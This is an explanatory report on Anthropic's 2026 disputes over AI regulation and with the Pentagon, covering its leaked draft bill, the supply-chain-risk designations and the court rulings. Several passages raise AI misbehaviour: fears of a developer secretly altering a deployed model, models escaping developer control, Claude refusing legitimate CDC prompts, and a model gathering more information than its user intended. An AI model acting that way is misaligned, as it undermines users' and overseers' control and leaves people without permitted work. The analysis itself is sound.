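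Amodei answered in a post on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and he pointed to the exemptions. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing. He thought open-weight models solve only part of that problem because people still need computers to run them. He wanted rules that allowed such models while dealing with their particular risks.

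Sacks replied that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for long lines. He said models would wait for testing while China went ahead without the same constraints. He thought the real disagreement was that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while his own side considered it "too powerful to centralize".

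Amodei's answer counters the fixed-cost argument, as the table shows, but exempting small firms would not spare a well-funded challenger from waiting in a queue to have its frontier model tested. Kahn, who sides with Amodei, concedes that large companies comply more cheaply and observes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison makes regulation look better than it should, because opening a restaurant costs very little next to training a frontier model. Kahn also notes that China has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, but a labelling rule doesn't delay a release the way a testing queue would.

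Baker's other complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge of capture. He blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI, which increases local opposition to data centres and makes business harder for the whole industry. Anthropic needs data centres as much as anyone. It could still gain an advantage if its rivals suffered more, but nothing in the exchange suggested that they did.

### Did the fear come before the business?

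Alexander first answers the cynics by pointing to people who have no AI company to enrich. In 2024, Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority.

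The survey is good evidence that AI companies didn't invent the fear. It is weaker evidence for Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are just as worried as insiders, because the figures he gives don't separate the two groups. Someone who answers 10% still thinks catastrophe is unlikely. A researcher can also want more safety research without wanting a licensing agency, so the survey does little to support any particular rule.

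Alexander also cites individual researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Yoshua Bengio, another of the three winners, turned to activism the same year. Yann LeCun, the third, is unworried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so a commercial interest in AI does not necessarily lead people to warn of catastrophe.

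The most persuasive witnesses are people who put their own money at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it was "gambling with our lives". These departures show that fear inside the companies is real. They are weaker evidence of what the executives who stayed want from lawmakers, and people who are independent of a company may still have ties to effective altruism. Paul Christiano, whom Alexander also cites, advised Open Philanthropy while he was at OpenAI.

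Amodei's record makes it hard to see his warnings as a sales pitch. In October 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he discussed the risk of superintelligence with a group that included Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early theorist of AI catastrophe. A 62-page transcript of the discussion survives. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

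Someone who has held a belief since 2013 can still write it into law in a way that suits his company in 2026. Economists call one form of this "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who sincerely wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales and the bootleggers who profited from the ban. At Anthropic, the people who sincerely want regulation could also be the ones who profit from it. Amodei argues that a careful company changes the industry's behaviour far more if it is at the frontier, and anyone who accepts this can in good conscience favour rules that help Anthropic. Even the cooperation he hoped for early on might look like a cartel to a company outside the coalition.

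Alexander also argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Anthropic's support for regulation made it enemies in the White House, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's list of other choices that hurt the company. These include its part in passing SB 53, strict biological safeguards, delaying a model, the clash with the Pentagon and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices hurt Anthropic a great deal, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. One item on the list is support for limits on chip exports, which also hold back Chinese competitors.

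The warnings also didn't visibly hurt sales. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. Anthropic's coding tools explain much of that growth, so it doesn't show that fear attracted customers. But a company may try a strategy even if it is risky or foolish, so Anthropic's requests to lawmakers are better evidence of its aims than how clever the supposed plot would be.

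### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices.

Rijo (2026) observes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the 37-page draft had no sponsor, had an empty "Findings" section, and never named Anthropic. Anthropic nevertheless confirmed that the text was its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the text represented the company's June framework and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

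The draft defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. It also has a revenue test of $500 million, which appears to separate a higher tier of developers from a lower one. The operation count includes the original training run and any later adjustment. On a broad reading, a startup that adapts someone else's large open-weight model would therefore have to count the operations used to train the original. Provisions like this worry small firms.

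Outside evaluators would examine the models every 180 days. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Department of Commerce.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court's first order could last 45 days.

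The draft would also override state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. These include California's SB 53 (which Anthropic had helped to pass), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep their laws on children, privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. In June, Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*.

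Safety advocates thought the draft fell well short of that. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. That bill requires licensed evaluators, whereas evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that these self-certified evaluators would compete to sell the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

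Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Under it, the court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law. Hashim adds that Commerce could never raise the standards, so tightening them would require another act of Congress. But he thinks the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

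Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the main choices in the company's draft bill. He wrote that the damage thresholds came from California law and that the power to halt a model is substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse. He conceded that the bar mustn't be so high that the government never uses this power, and he promised to narrow the bill's override of state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that some mistakes with frontier AI are permanent, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

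The draft fits Sacks's theory poorly. A company trying to shut out rivals would want demanding rules that few others could meet, but Anthropic proposed cheap audits and strict limits on the government. The draft would have given OpenAI, Google and any other large developer the same protection. Hashim thinks Anthropic was trying to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. That is still self-interest, and Anthropic was still writing the law that would govern it. But the draft would benefit large developers as a group, at the expense of regulators more than of startups.

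Amodei retreated further in early December. He said he had not read the text, that some congressional offices had asked for it, and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also admitted that the override of state laws was too broad and said federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reports. His account fits poorly with the company's October statement, which endorsed the bill's contents without any such reservation.

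### Too close to the industry?

Some people who fear AI catastrophe have the opposite complaint to Sacks's, that effective altruists have been too gentle with AI companies. Williams, who published his critique on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. In the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored SB 1047, warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. Bengio told Transformer in October that people who put safety first should leave frontier companies.

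This complaint has a financial side, because Anthropic's founders and early staff have pledged stock to charity. A group that hopes to receive some of those donations has a reason not to campaign for a halt to frontier development, since a halt would wipe out much of the stock's value.

The reaction to the leaked bill is evidence against the strongest form of the charge. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published Hashim's attack within three days. Calvin followed with a list of nine complaints about Anthropic's conduct, from its $500 billion in computing deals to the bill itself, and Amodei conceded that some of the examples were mistakes. Organisations close to the movement were willing to embarrass its richest potential source of donations. But they objected to the terms on which Anthropic should operate, whereas Williams wants a movement that would try to stop the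 industry altogether.

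## What did the US government do to Anthropic in 2026?

The Pentagon was still a satisfied customer of Anthropic in the autumn of 2025, when David Sacks was attacking the company's lobbying. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work that refuses fewer requests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down. Judge Rita Lin issued it in August in a lawsuit that Anthropic largely won, and neither side disputes most of the facts in it.

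The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. It also gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with the same ceiling. Until shortly before the break, only Anthropic had an AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

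Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms forbade the military to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. They allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The two restrictions were contractual promises that no technical measure enforced, and Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude.

The simplest form of the belief explanation fits this history poorly. Trump's Pentagon signed the July 2025 agreement six months after Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic, when the company's EA ties were already public. Something other than those ties must have changed before the government turned against the company.

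### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The change began with negotiations over GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a second lawsuit in Washington, the Pentagon demanded in September 2025 that Anthropic drop its usage policy and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. The Pentagon then extended the demand to every deployment of Claude, old and new.

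Under Secretary Emil Michael handled the talks for the Pentagon. Lazarus (2026) reports in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* that Michael, who had spent much of his career as a technology executive, argued that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that he later described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access would mean. Such dependence is a good reason to worry about a supplier's terms, even terms that have never caused trouble, and an equally good reason to bring in a second supplier, which the Pentagon was free to do.

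On 9 January 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, made the demand general policy. In a strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The order came in a passage on "Responsible AI" subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth also banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" that made their answers less truthful.

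The memorandum is some evidence for both the belief and the conduct explanations. Hegseth dismissed a worry central to the AI safety movement when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But he named neither Anthropic nor effective altruism, and his rule covered every vendor, so a developer with no EA ties would have had to drop the same two restrictions.

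### Anthropic's reasons for the two restrictions

Anthropic's case against lethal autonomous warfare is about reliability. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets with no human involved, and Anthropic had never trained or tested Claude for that. A language model draws its output from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time, and its wrong answers can sound confident. In an office, somebody may catch the mistake, but in a weapon with no operator it may kill soldiers or civilians before anyone notices.

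Anthropic objects to using present models in autonomous weapons, but it does not rule out such weapons permanently. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but he wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted.

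The restriction on surveillance has a different basis. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that this is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with the technology. If he is right, a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would permit this surveillance. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

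That last point is technical, but most of the surveillance argument is political. A more reliable model would weaken the case against autonomous weapons, but it would also make mass surveillance easier. Michael's argument about private companies is therefore stronger on surveillance, since legislators in a democracy normally decide what the government may do with data it has lawfully bought. Amodei might agree in principle, since he had called for "civil liberties-focused legislation" in an essay a month earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But Congress had passed no such legislation, and he did not want Claude used for mass surveillance in the meantime.

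Someone who thinks talk of extinction is absurd could still insist on both restrictions, because neither depends on the argument for AI catastrophe. That argument requires AI far more capable than people, pursuing goals its makers didn't intend. The case for the weapons restriction requires only a present-day model that makes mistakes, and the case for the surveillance restriction requires only a model that follows instructions.

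Still, the restrictions have some connection with the outlook of Anthropic's founders. Dario Amodei's January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", warns about AI's risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei wanted democracies to use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he absolutely ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He found autonomous weapons more complicated, and worried mainly that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

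This resembles the fear, common among effective altruists, that a small group could use AI to seize power. A person can dislike mass surveillance without sharing that fear, but the fear makes preventing such surveillance more urgent. Anthropic argued that giving up the restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". So Anthropic's outlook may help explain why it held out when a large customer was threatening to leave, which is part of the conduct explanation.

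### The ultimatum

The negotiations stayed polite in private, but the public tone was worse. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to March, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to. *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, a copy of the company's complaint posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes a Pentagon source who told reporters in February that "we are going to make sure they pay a price". Amodei discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons with *The New York Times* the same month.

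Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not question the security of its models. But he said that other vendors had never made such objections and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies.

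He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies to serve national defence. The government would have declared Anthropic essential to national security and compelled it to supply Claude without the two restrictions. Hegseth presented this as an alternative to the designation, but an official later told the press that he would do both.

Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", because one implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the other that Claude was necessary. They are not strictly incompatible, since an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but a government that really feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying its weapons planners. The Defense Production Act threat makes more sense as a way to get Claude on the Pentagon's terms, which suggests that Hegseth cared more about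 access at that point than about any danger from the product.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, though he conceded that the military makes military decisions and may choose its own contractors. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that hours before the deadline, Anthropic was still rejecting what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer. The government made the insults quoted in that headline while it was still negotiating with Anthropic.

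### Four measures and a threat

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it failed to help during a six-month phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also forbade the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

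The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two different statutes. The measures had very different reach:

| Measure | Whom it bound | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | All federal agencies | Ended use of Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and some others |
| Hegseth's contractor ban, 27 February | Every company doing business with the military | Forbade all commerce with Anthropic, including civilian work |
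| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Excluded Anthropic from the department's software and technology supply more broadly |
| Defense Production Act, threatened on 24 February | Anthropic | Would have forced it to supply Claude without the two restrictions |

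Congress passed what became Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The statute defines the danger as a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, conclude in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The law gives him no power over other agencies or over a contractor's business outside those systems.

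Section 4713 dates from 2018, when lawmakers were worried about the Russian software firm Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. It covers more kinds of technology, and a designation can start a process that excludes a company from the whole federal government. It also gives the company more protection, because the secretary must normally disclose the basis for a proposed designation and allow 30 days for a reply. Hegseth skipped this step by invoking an exception for urgent national security needs, even though he was letting the military keep using Claude for up to six months. To Anthropic's knowledge, no official had publicly used Section 4713 before.

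The broadest measures went well beyond what either statute describes. The Treasury, the State Department and the Federal Housing Finance Agency stopped using Claude because of Trump's order, although a housing regulator has little to do with sabotage of military systems. Hegseth's ban, taken literally, could have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude to build passenger jets. Michael read it more narrowly. "Boeing wants to use Anthropic to build commercial jets — have at it," he said on a podcast on 6 March, as Semafor reported. Amodei also read the designation letter narrowly in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), but Hegseth's post had appeared a week earlier, and customers had to guess which version the government would enforce.

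On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that day, The Information published a post Amodei had written for his staff on 27 February, which dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal as "safety theater". The letter reached Anthropic that evening. Semafor's sources said the leak angered the administration and spurred it to carry out the designation. But Hegseth's written determination is dated the day before the leak, so the leak may have affected when the letter went out but can't explain the decision.

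In his post, Amodei also blamed the government's disfavour on Anthropic's failure to support Trump, its support for AI regulation, and its refusal to give up the two restrictions. He did not give effective altruism as a reason. On 5 March he apologised for the post's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. Still, his explanation, which combines party politics with the company's conduct, fits the events at least as well as Hegseth's.

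By 6 March, the Pentagon had notified Congress and told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with the company, including the agreement worth up to $200 million.

### What Hegseth and Michael gave as reasons

In his post of 27 February, Hegseth described Anthropic as "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and later punned on the term as "defective altruism". He wrote that the company's "true objective" was to "seize veto power" over military operations, and that its stance was "fundamentally incompatible with American principles".

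Taken literally, the first phrase describes effective altruism as a disguise. Hegseth was accusing Anthropic of using moral talk to hide a desire for power, which is a complaint more about conduct and sincerity than about doctrine. He does attack beliefs elsewhere in the post, especially in the lines about American principles and "ideological whims". Trump, posting an hour earlier, was just as hostile to Anthropic's politics but did not mention effective altruism.

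Michael gave the official justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had called his decision final. The government's file contains no other analysis supporting the designations. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed a red line. He warned that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

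The District Court found nothing in the government's file that showed how Anthropic could do this. Once the military has installed a Claude model, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. A new version must pass the Pentagon's own tests before it replaces the old one. Government lawyers later argued instead that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in a future model before delivering it. That argument is harder to dismiss, because nobody can fully inspect a large neural network and tests can miss things, but this is true of every developer's models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

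In Michael's view, Anthropic's behavior set it apart. He complained that it had insisted on terms stricter than the law and had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He accused it of using the talks for its own "public relations" and of growing "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also objected that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations, even though their contract clearly permitted it.

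The alleged approval role is the most serious of these complaints. Michael later declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. If that is accurate, a commander in an emergency might have had to wait for Anthropic to respond. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy, which the Pentagon had accepted for about two years.

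The wartime complaint is weaker. It concerns a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. The government's file does not establish whether the executive doubted that the operation was legal or only that Claude could do the job. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use.

None of Michael's four complaints was about effective altruism, but four days after the memo he came closer to blaming Anthropic's outlook. On the podcast, he worried about a "policy bias" in Claude that came from "their constitution, their culture, their people". The constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. Because of this bias, he did not want the arms maker Lockheed Martin to use Claude to design weapons.

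Here Michael was using the company's beliefs to predict what its product would do. Lawfare summarises the government's legal case similarly, as a fear that hidden guardrails expressing Anthropic's "private view of morality" could endanger soldiers and civilians. This is more reasonable than hostility to a philosophy for its own sake, because a developer's values do shape its models, and an officer needs to know whether a model will refuse a lawful order.

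The government's only example of unwanted refusals was mild. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the file suggests malice. The military was using a different version, Claude Gov, which Anthropic had adapted to avoid such refusals. Anthropic added in its Washington brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and then undermined its systems in secret. A company that refuses openly risks losing the contract and warns its customer, which a saboteur would want to avoid.

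### The damage Anthropic expected

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and its executives estimated the losses in court filings. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that the head of Anthropic's public sector business expected to lose more than $150 million a year in recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said the whole company could lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

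Those figures differ mostly because Rao's estimate allowed for customers who might read Hegseth's ban as broadly as its wording permitted. He thought Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers had written to express fear or confusion. A partner working for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a rival model, which cost Anthropic an expected $100 million or more in future sales. A financial technology firm halved a $10 million contract, citing the Pentagon dispute.

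Anthropic supplied these figures as a plaintiff seeking emergency relief, so it had a strong incentive to make them large. The individual contracts are more persuasive than the company-wide total because they reflect decisions that customers had already made. Government lawyers later pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. But Lin had suspended Trump's order, the contractor ban and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March, so growth after that date is weak evidence of what the full set of measures would have cost.

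## Did the courts find that Anthropic was punished for its views?

In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington upheld a closely related measure, finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's opinions. Neither court found that officials had punished the company for effective altruism.

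Anthropic sued in two courts because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated it under two statutes. Judge Rita Lin heard the challenge to the Section 3252 designation, along with the claims against President Trump's order and Hegseth's contractor ban. Only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under Section 4713. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, describes this division and explains the appeals court's reasoning in detail in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

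### The early rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order suspending the three measures before her until the court decides the case. It left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and hire other suppliers by lawful means. According to a law firm's update published by Chambers, she described Trump's order as "a permanent debarment with absolutely no pre- or post-deprivation process", meaning that Anthropic had no hearing before or after the government barred it.

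The D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic similar relief on 8 April. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful, and they put the case on a fast schedule. But the Section 4713 designation stayed in force through the spring and summer, while Lin's injunction blocked the other measures.

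At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Trump appointees Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, sounded sympathetic to the government. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Their concern was reasonable, but it applies to every developer's models.

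Outside parties filed 15 friend-of-the-court briefs for Anthropic at the main stage of the D.C. Circuit case and one for the government, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, former secretaries of the armed services, Catholic moral theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. In another brief, filed by Gibson Dunn (2026), 149 former judges argued that there is no "national security" exception to ordinary judicial review. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wrote the brief for the government.

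Most of these groups have no obvious connection to effective altruism, so opposition to the designation extended well beyond the movement. But some had their own interests at stake. The trade associations represent government contractors, who feared that the Pentagon could treat them the same way.

### How courts test for retaliation

The government can choose its suppliers, but it can't punish a person or company for speech that the First Amendment protects. A plaintiff who alleges retaliation has to prove three things:

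1. The plaintiff engaged in protected speech or another protected activity.
2. The government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

If the plaintiff proves all three, the government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing without any wish to retaliate, not merely that it could have. For example, a city might cancel a snow-clearing contract a week after the contractor criticizes the mayor in a newspaper. The timing would suggest retaliation, but the city would win if it showed that the contractor had left half the streets uncleared and that it drops every contractor that does that.

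### Lin's finding on speech and motive

Both sides agreed that Lin could decide the case on the written record, according to Lawfare. There was no trial, so nobody cross-examined Hegseth or Under Secretary Emil Michael about their motives. Lin had to infer those motives from what officials wrote and did.

In her 27 August order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin first considered whether the case involved speech. The government said it involved only a contract negotiation. Lin disagreed because Dario Amodei had explained Anthropic's two usage restrictions to Hegseth in person and defended them publicly in an essay, a newspaper interview and a statement. The proper limits on military AI are a matter of public concern, and the Supreme Court held in a 2018 case about public-sector unions that contract bargaining can raise such matters.

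Lin's argument covers what Anthropic said about its restrictions. She treated its bargaining position, the refusal to sell without those restrictions, separately. The rest of the retaliation claim therefore depended on whether officials were reacting to the refusal or to the publicity.

The government didn't dispute the second part of the test. Lin cited the threat to Anthropic's business and the fears of others in the industry, including 38 AI workers who told her the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

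On motive, Lin quoted Hegseth's post of 27 February, including his line about "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". She read it alongside his complaints about "arrogance", "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and concluded that he had tied the punishment to Anthropic's "attitude and rhetoric in the press". She treated the phrase as evidence that Hegseth objected to how Anthropic talked. She did not examine what effective altruists believe or whether Anthropic's leaders believed it.

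Lin also used the passage to interpret Trump and Hegseth's charge that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military. She reasoned that this meant public pressure, since the private talks had been respectful and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

This is one of the weaker steps in her argument. Trump complained in the same sentence that Anthropic wanted the military to obey its terms of service, and Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power". Both statements fit a dispute over contract terms at least as well as one over publicity.

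Michael's memo of 2 March is better evidence for her conclusion. In it he complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" (the Department of War), and he listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Giving press criticism as a reason for a penalty largely meets the third part of the test.

Lin also relied on timing, since the penalties came the day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. But they also came on 27 February, the deadline Hegseth had set three days earlier, so the timing fits a contract dispute equally well. The way the penalties were announced is more revealing, because Trump and Hegseth published them on social media before the Pentagon had begun making the findings that a designation requires. Lin thought this made little sense except as an attempt to make an example of Anthropic.

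### Would the government have acted anyway?

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Its lawyers pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials had acted only when the company would not give up the restrictions.

Lin answered that the restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a high security clearance. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news. This is strong evidence that the restrictions alone did not alarm the Pentagon, although its demands had changed by then and it may have come to dislike terms it once accepted.

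Lin also pointed to an argument by the government's own lawyers, who had said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. If so, she reasoned, accepting the contract would not have spared Anthropic the penalties, so its refusal couldn't explain them.

That inference is weaker. A customer has less reason to fear obstruction from a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses". Hegseth's 24 February ultimatum is probably the government's best evidence, because he demanded a change to the contract and did not ask Anthropic to stop talking.

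The government also asked why the Pentagon would have kept negotiating if it had been angry about speech. Lin thought Michael and Amodei were bargaining by email while Hegseth and Trump prepared a public punishment. She found it plausible that officials would have made a quiet deal afterwards, and considered this consistent with retaliation.

The breadth of the measures is the hardest part to explain on the government's account. If the Pentagon had simply lost patience with a contract, it could have ended the contract and bought a different model. It did not need to interfere with civilian agencies or its contractors' civilian work.

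The government asked for the more lenient test that courts use when it acts as an employer or a customer, which weighs a person's speech against the government's need to run its operations. Lin held that the measures were too broad for this test to apply, because an ordinary customer has no power to forbid other companies to trade with a supplier. The government's lawyer had conceded that the test covers only decisions to keep or end a contract. Lin added that the government would lose even under the lenient test, because the measures were far out of proportion to a danger that was still hypothetical. When she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

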